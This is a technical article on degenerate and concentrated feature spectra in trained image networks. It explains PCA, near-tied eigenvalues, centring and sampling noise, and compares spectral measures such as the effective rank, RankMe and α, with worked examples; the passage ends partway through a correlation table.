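# Degenerate Feature Spectra in Trained Image Networks: Diagnosis and Consequences for Interpretation

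## Feature covariances, eigenvalues and the two meanings of "degenerate"

A trained image network turns each picture into vectors of numbers, layer by layer. If a layer outputs 768 numbers, pictures could in principle vary in 768 independent directions, but they usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions and measures the variation along each. The layer's feature spectrum is the list of those amounts, largest first. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network has learned from its internal numbers, use the directions with the most variation as a guide to what the layer represents.

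"Degenerate" has two meanings. Mathematicians call a distribution degenerate when it has no variation in some directions, while physicists call an energy level degenerate when several distinct states share it. Research on neural networks uses both meanings, but for different problems. A layer may use few directions, or it may use several directions so equally that nobody can tell them apart.

### What a layer outputs

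A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. Each filter produces its own grid of values, called a channel. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) uses a layer of the convolutional network GoogLeNet that has 19 × 19 positions and 528 channels. Each position gives a vector of 528 values, and the whole image, flattened into a single row, gives 190,608. Final layers are much smaller. The common ResNets end in 512 values per image (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) or 2,048 (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101), according to *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (2025).

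The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts an image into square patches and uses a learned linear map to turn each patch into a vector, or token. Later layers update every token with a weighted mix of information from the others, an operation called attention. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide yields 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. Many models add a CLS token, which represents the whole image. In *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026) study a model with patches 14 pixels wide, which has 256 patch tokens and a CLS token, each a vector of 768 numbers.

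A feature vector is the output of one layer for one image, one image position or one token. Stacking n of these vectors as rows gives an n × d matrix X, with one column per feature. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,697 pretrained vision models, taking one vector per image from the last layer before the classifier. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, every matrix has 50,000 rows, and the number of columns depends on the model.

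### Covariance, eigenvectors and eigenvalues

For example, a layer with two features might give four images the feature vectors (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6). Their mean is (5, 5), and subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The variance of the first feature is the average of its squared values, (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the second feature has the same variance. The covariance of the two is the average of their products, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. It is positive because the features tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix holds all these numbers:

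$$C = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

where X is the matrix after subtraction of the mean.

An eigenvector of C is a nonzero vector v that C stretches or shrinks without turning, so that Cv = λv, where the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Here C sends (1, 1) to (9, 9), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. It sends (1, −1) to itself, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector, and the eigenvalues add up to the total variance, here 5 + 5 = 10. So 90% of the variation among the four images lies along the diagonal (1, 1), which can't be seen from either feature alone.

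The spectrum of this matrix is 9, 1. In general, a covariance matrix of d features has d eigenvalues, λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ ... ≥ λd, and because it is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. PCA keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Ettori (2026) explains in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* that no other projection onto k dimensions preserves more variance, and that the amount preserved is the sum of these k eigenvalues.

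Multiplying in the other order gives XXᵀ, which compares images or tokens instead of features. With the same scaling, it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the feature covariance matrix but different eigenvectors. In the example, its eigenvalues are 9, 1, 0 and 0. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026) tracks both matrices during the training of a small vision transformer, as complementary views of the same vectors.

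### Concentrated spectra and near-equal eigenvalues

The spectrum 9, 1 is concentrated because one direction holds most of the variance. If the first two images were moved closer to the mean, to (6, 6) and (4, 4), both features would have variance 1, their covariance would be 0, and C would be the identity matrix. The identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so every direction would be an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Software would still return two principal directions, but the data would give no reason to prefer them to any other perpendicular pair.

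Measured data almost never have exactly equal eigenvalues, but nearly equal ones cause almost the same problem. Adding 0.01 to the top left entry of the identity matrix gives eigenvectors along the two feature axes, while adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries instead gives eigenvectors along the diagonals, 45 degrees away. For the earlier matrix, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, adding 0.01 to the top left entry rotates the eigenvectors by less than 0.04 degrees.

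Spectral concentration is a good name for the case where a few directions hold most of the eigenvalue sum. Near-degenerate eigenvalues are eigenvalues so close that noise can rotate their eigenvectors into one another. Either condition can occur without the other, as four invented spectra show, each with six eigenvalues that add up to 100:

| Eigenvalues | Concentrated? | Near-degenerate? |
|---|---|---|
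| 80, 15, 4, 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 | yes | no |
| 49.6, 49.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.08, 0.02 | yes | yes, the leading pair |
| 30.5, 22.8, 17.1, 12.8, 9.6, 7.2 | no | no |
| 17.0, 16.9, 16.7, 16.6, 16.5, 16.3 | no | yes, all six |

The spectrum that begins 49.6, 49.4 is easy to misread. Two directions hold 99% of the variance, so the plane they span is very well determined, and a scree plot (a plot of the eigenvalues in order) looks like a clean two-factor result. But the individual axes within that plane are close to arbitrary. A spectrum with several eigenvalues of exactly zero is degenerate in both senses, because those eigenvalues are also equal to one another. The directions a layer does not use therefore have no preferred axes either.

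Real spectra can show both conditions at once. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, computed the covariance of raw 5 × 5 pixel patches from CIFAR-10. The largest eigenvalue was 12.3 and the next only 1.45, while the ninth and tenth were nearly tied at 0.128 and 0.126. They then repeated the calculation on a second set of 30,000 images and took the inner product of matching eigenvectors, which is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.9999996 for the leading eigenvector and still 0.990 for the nearly tied ones, because each set supplied 27 million patches and sampling noise therefore rotated the eigenvectors very little.

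Maennel and colleagues trained two groups of 30 networks and computed, for each group, the covariance of its 1,920 first-layer filters, which are weights rather than features. The fifth and sixth eigenvalues were 0.107 and 0.104. The fifth eigenvector from one group was 0.86 times the fifth from the other minus 0.36 times the sixth, a rotation of roughly 23 degrees within a plane that stayed fairly stable between groups. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix in this way, but they don't always. The eighth and ninth eigenvalues, 0.078 and 0.077, were even closer, yet their eigenvectors agreed better between groups, at 0.946 and 0.924.

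Whether two eigenvalues are too close to treat as distinct depends on the number of samples. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, propose treating two neighbouring eigenvalues as equal, given 1,000 samples, when the drop from one to the next is under 21% of the larger. By that standard, the first two eigenvalues of the spectrum that begins 30.5, 22.8 are distinct, but only narrowly, since the drop is about 25%.

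### Why the directions matter to interpretability

Many methods treat a principal direction as a candidate concept. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) decomposes a layer's activations into perpendicular directions, ranks them by their effect on the network's output, then refines the top-ranked ones until each isolates a single concept. The method explicitly assumes that concept directions are perpendicular. Even when they are, if two eigenvalues are nearly equal, PCA can return blends of two concepts instead of the concepts themselves, and only the refinement step can separate them.

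Szwagier and Pennec apply PCA to 500 patches, each 8 × 8 pixels, from photographs of flowers. The leading principal components do not look like anything in particular. Their method groups the first two eigenvalues together and the next three together, and samples from the corresponding two- and three-dimensional subspaces show smooth, low-frequency patterns in all orientations. The structure is a property of each subspace as a whole, and the individual principal components are more or less random directions within it.

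The colourful pictures that accompany many vision models depend on the same directions. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a family of vision transformers trained without labels, projects patch features onto three principal components and displays them as red, green and blue. The signs of the components are arbitrary (eight combinations), as is their assignment to colours (six), so the paper tries all 48 variants and publishes the one judged most compelling. These variants all use the same three axes, but if the three eigenvalues were nearly equal, any rotation of the axes would be just as legitimate, giving a continuum of possible pictures. *vividRGB* (2026) makes such a choice explicit. It reduces DINOv3's 768-value patch vectors to 16 components, then shows either the first three as they are or the first three after a varimax rotation, a standard method that turns the axes so that each depends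 on fewer of the original coordinates.

Researchers also use principal directions to compare networks. Pandolfo and colleagues compared the first 20 principal components of two models on CIFAR-10, for five pairs of models. Some of the heatmaps looked unstructured, while directions computed from a graph of nearest neighbours still matched up in recognisable patterns. They attribute this to the graph capturing a structure that survives changes to the model. That may be right, but near-degenerate eigenvalues would also make a component-by-component heatmap look unstructured, even if the two layers spanned the same space.

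Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) recommends, does not have this weakness. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes it as comparing every component of one layer with every component of the other and weighting each comparison by the variance the two components explain. Rotating components that have equal eigenvalues therefore leaves the score unchanged. Concentrated variance, however, does distort CKA. If two layers had identical components and both had the spectrum that begins 80, 15, the match between their leading components would supply 96% of the score, leaving 4% for the other five.

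Researchers also fit probes, which are simple classifiers trained on feature vectors to detect a concept such as "red". *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) trains probes for combinations of two attributes, such as colour and shape. With N options for each attribute, there are N² probe vectors, which the method projects onto their first 2N − 2 principal components. When N is 5, there are 25 vectors and 8 components. Near-ties among the eigenvalues of those 8 components don't affect the projection, because it uses only the space they span. A near-tie between the eighth and ninth eigenvalues would matter, because noise would then determine which direction was kept.

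### Related matrices and the term "spectral collapse"

Covariance describes how features vary. Other symmetric matrices, with spectra of their own, describe how the loss or the output responds to changes. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, define three that concern the weights, and Bond and colleagues define one that concerns the features:

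- The loss Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
- The generalized Gauss–Newton matrix is the Hessian without the term that contains second derivatives of the network's outputs.
- The empirical neural tangent kernel is JJᵀ, where the Jacobian J holds the first derivatives of the outputs on a set of examples with respect to the weights.
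- The pullback metric is JᵀJ, where J holds the first derivatives of the output with respect to the features, so its eigenvalues measure how strongly the output reacts to a change in each feature direction.

Bond and colleagues call the pullback metric "degenerate (singular)", meaning that some of its eigenvalues are zero. In their setting, a feature map of 257 × 768 numbers has 197,376 dimensions. If the output is the 768-value CLS vector, at least 196,608 of the eigenvalues must be zero.

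None of these spectra can replace the covariance spectrum. If the network's output in the two-feature example is the first feature minus the second, then JᵀJ has eigenvalue 0 along (1, 1), which holds 90% of the variance, and eigenvalue 2 along (1, −1), which holds the other 10%.

The phrase "spectral collapse" therefore needs care. Prakash and colleagues use it for the loss Hessian of a network that loses curvature in most directions as it learns one task after another. *GeoLAN* (2026) uses it for the singular values of attention matrices in language models. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses "functional rank collapse" for the Jacobian of a vision encoder. In *The Inductive Bottleneck* (2025), a collapsed representation is one whose token covariance has many eigenvalues near zero, so its variance is concentrated in the remaining directions.

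Dhinagar, Chhatbar and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Eigengap*, also use "spectral collapse" to describe a feature covariance, but they mean a different failure. They work on medical images, where examples are scarce. In their account, collapse happens when the sampling error in the covariance exceeds the eigenvalue of an informative direction, so that the estimated eigenvector mixes with directions of pure noise. This is much closer to near-degeneracy than to loss of rank, and more images can fix it without changing the network. "Spectral entropy" is similarly ambiguous. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) computes it from the covariance of activations, but notes that earlier work computed it from a network's weights. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether the same network has collapsed and both be correct.

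## Choosing the activations and estimating their covariance

A network has no single feature spectrum, because the eigenvalues depend on which vectors become the rows of the matrix X and how those vectors are processed before the covariance calculation.

### Layer and normalisation

Spectra change with depth. In *TGO-I*, Kapil and Upla (2026) measured every block of a small vision transformer, ViT-Small/16, and found that the variance was spread over more directions in deep blocks than in the patch embeddings that enter the first block.

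The size of the activations changes too. Tian, Xu and Li, in *Distillation Dynamics*, ran 32 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, through the 24-layer vision transformer CaiT-S24. The average activation shrank towards the middle layers and then grew again. Doubling every activation quadruples every eigenvalue but leaves each one's share of the total unchanged, so comparisons between layers should use shares. (The same paper plots an entropy that falls and rises in a similar way, but it comes from a histogram of activation values, not from eigenvalues.)

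Naming the layer does not fully specify the activations, because most blocks also normalise their inputs. Vision transformers usually use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of each token's features, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each feature by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. The division gives all tokens the same length. Without it, a token ten times as long as the others contributes a hundred times as much to the sum of squares. The subtraction makes each token's features sum to zero, which leaves the covariance with at least one eigenvalue of exactly zero.

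The learned factors alone can concentrate a spectrum. In the earlier two-feature example, the first direction held 90% of the variance. Multiplying the first feature by 10 raises that share to 99.6%, although the four images are as easy to tell apart as before. Convolutional networks more often use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation over many images. On these four images, it would undo the multiplication and return the share to 90%.

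### Subtracting the mean

A covariance matrix requires centring, which means subtracting the mean vector μ from every row. Some studies skip this step and use the uncentred matrix M = XᵀX/n. Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, works out how the two are related:

$$C = M - \mu\mu^\top$$

Centring therefore lowers the sum of the eigenvalues by ‖μ‖², the squared length of the mean. The two sets of eigenvalues also interlace, so the kth centred eigenvalue lies between the kth and (k+1)th uncentred ones.

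The mean of the four example images was (5, 5), so ‖μ‖² is 50. Without centring, the eigenvalues are 59 and 1 instead of 9 and 1, because the mean points along the first eigenvector and adds all 50 to its eigenvalue. If the same images had been scattered around (5, −5), the uncentred eigenvalues would be 51 and 9, and the first eigenvector would be (1, −1), the direction in which the images vary least.

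*Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (Li, Wang and Li, 2022) reports eigenvalues for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using raw pixels rather than network features. The first eigenvalue was about 38 times the second before centring and about 3 times the second after, so most of its apparent dominance came from the average image.

Network features are at least as prone to this problem. Many convolutional networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their features have positive means. All entries of M are then non-negative and, as Honeine notes, its first eigenvector has only positive components under mild conditions. If the token vectors all have the same norm, their average cosine similarity provides a quick check. Taken over all pairs, including each token with itself, this average equals ‖μ‖² as a fraction of the uncentred total. An average of 0.4 means that the first uncentred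 eigenvalue accounts for at least 40% of the total, even if the tokens vary equally in all directions.

The covariance also depends on the choice of mean. Subtracting the mean of the whole dataset keeps the differences between images. Subtracting each image's own mean leaves only the variation within images, and subtracting each class's mean leaves the variation within classes.

### Pooled features, patch tokens and the CLS token

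A ResNet-50 turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a final map of 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels. Analysts can keep all 49 positions as separate rows or average them into one pooled vector. The covariance over all positions equals the covariance of the pooled vectors plus the average covariance within an image. Pooling discards the within-image covariance, which includes, for example, the difference between a dog and the grass behind it. Pooling also leaves only one row per image. With 1,000 images, the centred matrix has rank at most 999, so at least 1,049 of the covariance matrix's 2,048 eigenvalues are zero whatever the network has learned.

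For vision transformers, the choice of activations includes which tokens to use. Kapil and Upla stacked all 197 tokens from each of 1,000 validation images, which gave 197,000 rows of 384 features. Only one row in 197 is a CLS token, so the spectrum almost entirely reflects the patch tokens. A distance δ between the average CLS token and the average patch adds only about 0.005 δ² to the variance in that direction, so δ would have to be about 14 standard deviations to double it. The final CLS vectors on their own had the least concentrated spectrum in the network, which could not have been seen from the combined matrix.

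CLS and patch tokens also respond differently to normalisation. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) measured cosine similarities before and after the LayerNorm that precedes attention, averaged over 1,000 images. LayerNorm made the similarity between CLS and patch tokens negative in DINOv2, which is trained without labels, and in the supervised DeiT-III. In two modified versions of DINOv2, this similarity was close to zero after LayerNorm. The similarity among patch tokens fell only slightly and stayed positive.

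Marouani and colleagues trace the separation to features that are large for one token type only. Late in one model, a feature with large values in the patches was almost zero in the CLS token. Because LayerNorm has a separate learned factor for each feature, it can scale the two types differently. A combined matrix mixes two distributions whose relative position depends on the measurement point in the block, so separate spectra are easier to interpret.

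### One image or a whole dataset

The patches of a single image can also form a matrix. *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* compares this choice with a dataset-wide matrix in 14 vision transformers, using last-layer patch tokens from 1,000 ImageNet validation images. It first computes principal directions for each image separately and counts how many are needed to capture 95% of that image's energy (the sum of squared activations). It then computes one set of principal directions from all the images together and counts how many of those are needed to capture 95% of each image's energy. Both calculations are uncentred.

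In CaiT-S24, which has 384 features, 61 directions are enough for 99% of images if each image has its own directions, and 302 are enough if the images share them. The table gives these counts for seven of the models. DINOv2 and MAE learned without labels, CLIP from images with captions, and the others from class labels.

| Model | Features | 80% of energy: own directions | 80%: shared | 95% of energy: own directions | 95%: shared |
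|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 192 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 71 |
| CaiT-S24 | 384 | 14 | 167 | 61 | 302 |
| DeiT-Small | 384 | 30 | 205 | 89 | 324 |
| ViT-Large | 1,024 | 5 | 255 | 39 | 694 |
| ViT-Base (DINOv2) | 768 | 19 | 384 | 67 | 606 |
| ViT-Base (CLIP) | 768 | 6 | 129 | 60 | 502 |
| ViT-Base (MAE) | 768 | 1 | 1 | 34 | 235 |

The directions along which a layer's activations vary change from image to image. If the activations for one image's patches vary only along (1, 1) and those for another's only along (1, −1), one direction is enough to describe the variation within either image, but two are required to describe both. A concentrated spectrum for one image is therefore no evidence that the layer uses few directions across images.

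Part of the gap is arithmetic, because an image with 196 patches can't fill more than 196 directions, and directions fitted to one image always suit it better than shared ones. But 196 vectors of pure noise with 384 independent features would need about 150 directions for 95% of the energy, far more than 61. A stricter control would use one patch from each of 196 images, since these patches share the dataset's uneven spectrum. The same paper reports the pattern in four ResNets, but that evidence is weaker because each image has only 49 positions and so can fill at most 49 directions.

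The missing centring may explain the rows for ViT-Tiny and MAE, where one shared direction holds at least 80% of the energy in 99% of images. That direction could be little more than the mean, or it could come from a few features with very large values. Only a centred calculation would distinguish these cases.

The paper uses rotation to explain why small transformers gain little from copying the features of larger ones. Copying CaiT-S24 raised the accuracy of DeiT-Tiny, which has 192 features, only from 74.86% to 75.07%. After DeiT-Tiny's last block was widened to 384 features, the same method gave 76.53%. However, a fixed linear map from 192 to 384 features gave 76.40%, even though such a map can't follow a rotating subspace or reach more than 192 directions. There is good evidence that the features rotate, but this experiment is weak evidence that the rotation makes them hard to copy.

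### Which images

The mix of classes affects the spectrum because the total covariance includes the spread of the class means. For two classes whose means lie a distance δ apart, this spread adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance along the line between them, where p is the share of images in the first class. The added variance is 0.25δ² for an even split, 0.09δ² for 90 to 10 and about 0.01δ² for 99 to 1. A rare class can therefore have a clear direction but barely appear in the spectrum. Unequal class sizes can also separate eigenvalues that would be tied in a balanced sample.

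The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of images from each class. Where that isn't possible, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that weights each sample by the ratio of its intended frequency to its actual frequency.

Training images and held-out images can also give different spectra. After long training, a classifier's features for its training images cluster tightly around their class means, while features for new images usually cluster less tightly. Training images are useful for studying what the optimisation did, and held-out images for studying how the layer treats new pictures. Random crops and colour changes add variance, so researchers should either turn them off or report them. Whether an image is held out depends on what the model was trained on, so the CIFAR-10 training images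 are held out for a model that learned from other pictures.

### Sampling error and the Marchenko–Pastur law

Even with all these choices fixed, a finite sample distorts the spectrum. Suppose a layer produced pure noise: d independent features, each with variance σ². Every true eigenvalue would then be σ². The eigenvalues computed from n independent samples nevertheless spread out, and for large n and d, with n greater than d, they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Their density is

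$$f(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2(d/n)\,\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm=\sigma^2\left(1\pm\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

between the lower edge λ₋ and the upper edge λ₊, and zero outside them.

The final CLS vectors of ViT-Small/16 have d = 384 dimensions. With n = 1,000 images, d/n is 0.384 and its square root is 0.620. If all 384 true eigenvalues equal σ² = 1, the sample eigenvalues fall smoothly from an upper edge of 1.620² = 2.62 to a lower edge of 0.380² = 0.14, so the first is about 18 times the last. Too few samples therefore make a spectrum look more concentrated than it is and hide ties between eigenvalues. They also rotate the eigenvectors, which is a separate error.

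| Independent samples (384 features) | d/n | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.384 | 0.14 | 2.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.0384 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| 197,000 | 0.0019 | 0.91 | 1.09 |

Ettori uses the law as a baseline for activations, treats eigenvalues clearly outside the noise range as structure, and compresses networks by projecting them onto the corresponding directions.

Summary measures inherit the distortion. One of them is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which counts directions and gives large eigenvalues more weight. Chun and colleagues show that, for independent samples of similar length,

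$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{samples}} + \frac{1}{\text{features}} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}$$

The middle term applies when researchers record only some of the neurons, as in a brain. In an artificial network they can record every neuron, so the term drops out. For a layer with a true value of 100, the estimate would then be about 50 from 100 images, 91 from 1,000 and 99 from 10,000.

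The bias comes from products in which the same sample appears more than once, and the corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues omits those products. They tested it on a language model with 4,096 features and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for the limited number of sentences was enough, while correcting only for the number of features did no better than the raw formula.

All of this assumes independent samples, but patches from the same image are not independent. Neighbouring patches often show the same object, and attention mixes information between them. The low rank of single images is a sign of this dependence. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution and its values at any two patches of an image have a correlation of 0.3. Then 196,000 patches from 1,000 images estimate its variance only as precisely as about 10,600 independent samples would. Even an unlimited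 number of patches per image would be equivalent to only about 11,100 independent samples. The upper edge of 1.09 is therefore too low for the 197,000 tokens of ViT-Small/16. Adding images reduces the error much more than adding patches per image, and the error should be estimated by resampling whole images.

Real features also break the law's other assumptions, since they are correlated and some vary much more than others. An eigenvalue above the upper edge shows that the features are not independent noise of equal variance, but it doesn't show that its direction is meaningful, because a single noisy feature with a large variance can produce one. The edge also depends on σ². Setting σ² to the average variance of all features includes the strong directions, which raises the edge and can hide weaker ones.

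Shuffling the data gives a more realistic baseline. For each feature separately, the analyst reassigns its values to images at random, then recomputes the spectrum. This preserves each feature's distribution but removes most of its dependence on the other features. With patch tokens, all of an image's values for a feature should move together to preserve the dependence between patches.

### What a report of a spectrum must state

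- The model, its training data and the exact point of measurement, including whether it comes before or after normalisation and the nonlinear function.
- What one row represents: a pooled image, an image position, a patch token or a CLS token.
- Whether the matrix covers one image or many, with the number of images, rows and features.
- Which images went in, how many came from each class, whether the model had trained on them, and any random cropping or other alteration.
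- Which mean was subtracted, if any, and any rescaling of features or rows.
- Whether the eigenvalues are raw values or shares of the total, and which matrix they belong to.
- The noise baseline, with the number of samples treated as independent.
- How much the result changes with a second set of images or when whole images are resampled.
- The eigenvalues themselves, since a single summary number can't show where the gaps and near-ties are.

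## Measuring how concentrated a spectrum is

Comparing two lists of 768 eigenvalues by eye is hard, so most studies reduce each spectrum to one number. Six such numbers are common, and several have more than one definition. The same layer can look concentrated by one measure and well spread by another.

### Six measures

Let p_i = λ_i / Σλ be the share of the total variance along the i-th eigenvector.

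- The top-component share is p₁. Some papers call it anisotropy, and others report 1 − p₁ as an isotropy score.
- The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ² as before, can also be written 1 / Σp². If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly k.
- The effective rank is exp(−Σ p ln p), the exponential of the entropy of the shares. It also equals k in that case.
- The stable rank is usually Σλ / λ₁, which is 1 divided by the top-component share.
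- The numerical rank is the number of eigenvalues above a threshold, typically a small fraction of the largest.
- The power-law exponent α measures how fast the eigenvalues decay. If λ_i is proportional to i^(−α), a plot of log λ_i against log i is a straight line with slope −α. At α = 0 the spectrum is flat, and at α = 1 the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first.

Here are all six for three invented spectra, each with ten eigenvalues that add up to 1:

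| Measure | Ten of 0.1 | One of 0.91, nine of 0.01 | Two of 0.46, eight of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-component share | 10% | 91% | 46% |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Effective rank | 10 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Stable rank, Σλ / λ₁ | 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Numerical rank, threshold 1% of λ₁ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Numerical rank, threshold 5% of λ₁ | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| α, fitted to all ten | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

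The measures differ mainly in how much weight they give to small eigenvalues. For the spectrum that begins with 0.91, the participation ratio is 1 / (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²) = 1.21. The nine small eigenvalues have little effect because, once squared, they add only 0.0009 to a denominator of 0.829. They affect the effective rank much more, since they hold 9% of the variance but supply 83% of the entropy. The stable rank depends only on the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance. For any spectrum, the stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the effective rank, which is at most the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

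The numerical rank depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 1% to 5% of λ₁ cuts the rank from 10 to 1 in one spectrum and from 10 to 2 in another.

The exponent α is higher for the spectrum with two large eigenvalues than for the one with a single dominant eigenvalue, although the latter is more concentrated by top-component share, participation ratio and effective rank. A straight line fits neither spectrum well (R² is 0.70 and 0.52). If the fit leaves out the first two eigenvalues, α drops to 0 for both.

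### One name, several formulas

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Papers differ in which matrix they apply this formula to. The squared singular values of the centred feature matrix X are proportional to the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix C, so the stable rank of X is Σλ / λ₁. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) uses this version. Kapil and Upla apply the formula to C, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, and get Σλ² / λ₁². For 768 eigenvalues that fall as 1/i, the first version gives 7.2 and the second gives 1.6.

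The effective rank has a similar problem, with larger consequences. Kapil and Upla compute it from eigenvalues, as does *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025), a study of human visual cortex. RankMe, a popular version from Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), uses singular values. When the data are centred, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so directions with little variance count for far more. For the two uneven spectra in the table, using singular values would raise the effective rank from 1.6 to 5.8 and from 3.0 to 6.5.

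The difference can be much larger with more features. Suppose one eigenvalue is still 0.91, but the remaining 0.09 is spread over 900 eigenvalues of 0.0001 instead of nine of 0.01. The participation ratio stays at 1.2 and the effective rank rises from 1.6 to 2.5, but RankMe rises from 5.8 to 643. RankMe can therefore be high even when a single direction holds 91% of the variance.

RankMe also does not centre the features. In the self-supervised training runs of *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026), the mean was the largest direction in the spectrum. Its share fell during training, which raised RankMe, although RankMe still rose in most runs after the mean was subtracted.

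Exponents also depend on whether they are fitted to eigenvalues or singular values. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), a study of text models, fits α to singular values, so an eigenvalue exponent of 1 corresponds to an α of 0.5 in that paper.

### Reference values from 26 encoders

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* reports two of these measures for 26 pretrained encoders on ImageNet validation images. In 23 of the encoders, the first component holds between 6% (DINOv2 ViT-B/14) and 11% of the variance. It holds 78% in a supervised ConvNeXt-Base, a recent type of convolutional network. The other two exceptions are MAE vision transformers, which learned by reconstructing hidden patches. The first component holds 67% of the variance in ViT-B/16 and 29% in ViT-L/16.

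Neither architecture nor supervision explains these differences. ConvNeXt-Large is also supervised, but its top-component share is only 11%, and a supervised ViT-B/16's is 6%.

The survey divides the participation ratio by the number of features. DINOv2 ViT-B/14 scores 0.22, or about 169 of its 768 dimensions. ConvNeXt-Base scores 0.00 after rounding, but its top-component share, p₁, of 78% allows a more precise estimate. Since Σp² lies between p₁² and p₁² + (1 − p₁)², the participation ratio is between about 1.5 and 1.7.

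The values listed for ConvNeXt-Large are inconsistent with this bound. With a top-component share of 11%, its participation ratio can be at most about 91, which is 0.06 of its 1,536 features, but the listed value is 0.12. One of the two listed numbers must be wrong or based on a different definition, so anyone who needs a baseline for this model should recompute both.

### Early evidence that the numbers predict accuracy

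Interest in these measures grew because they need no labels. Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR and VICReg train a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Researchers normally judge the result by training a linear classifier on the features, which requires labelled images and takes more work than computing a number from the spectrum alone.

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with five self-supervised methods, varying settings such as the learning rate and the weights of the loss terms. These methods attach a small extra network, the projector, during training and discard it afterwards. They computed RankMe on 25,600 projector outputs and compared it with the accuracy of linear classifiers on the features of the network without its projector, across 11 datasets. Within each method, networks with a higher RankMe tended to yield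 more accurate classifiers.

RankMe also helped choose settings. In nine searches, each over one setting, the run with the highest RankMe had an average accuracy at most 1.2 percentage points below that of the run chosen using ImageNet labels. With a rule based on α, the gap was up to 5.5 points.

Garrido and colleagues argue that features spanning too few directions limit how well a linear classifier can fit the labels, because the classifier can't raise the rank of its input by more than one. This argument covers only the fit to the training data, and it no longer applies once the rank exceeds the number of classes. They therefore call high rank necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy, and warn against comparing different methods by RankMe.

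The α studies began with neuroscientists' finding that responses in the visual cortex of mice have a spectrum with α close to 1. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) added some theoretical support in *α-ReQ*. They prove for linear regression that a large α slows training by gradient descent, while a small α weakens their upper bound on the error. They therefore expected a "Goldilocks" zone for α around 1.

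They tested this on nine networks trained on ImageNet: three VGGs (an older type of convolutional network), three ResNets and three vision transformers. At several depths in each network, they fitted α and trained a linear classifier on the features. α was below 1 in most intermediate layers of the convolutional networks, above 1 in most intermediate layers of the vision transformers, and close to 1 in the deepest layers of all nine networks.

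*Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, a 2022 preprint by Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, reports correlations between α and accuracy. If accuracy peaks at α = 1, the correlation should be positive when α is below 1 and negative when it is above 1.

| Dataset | Layers with α < 1 | Layers with α > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects) | 0.493 | −0.922 |
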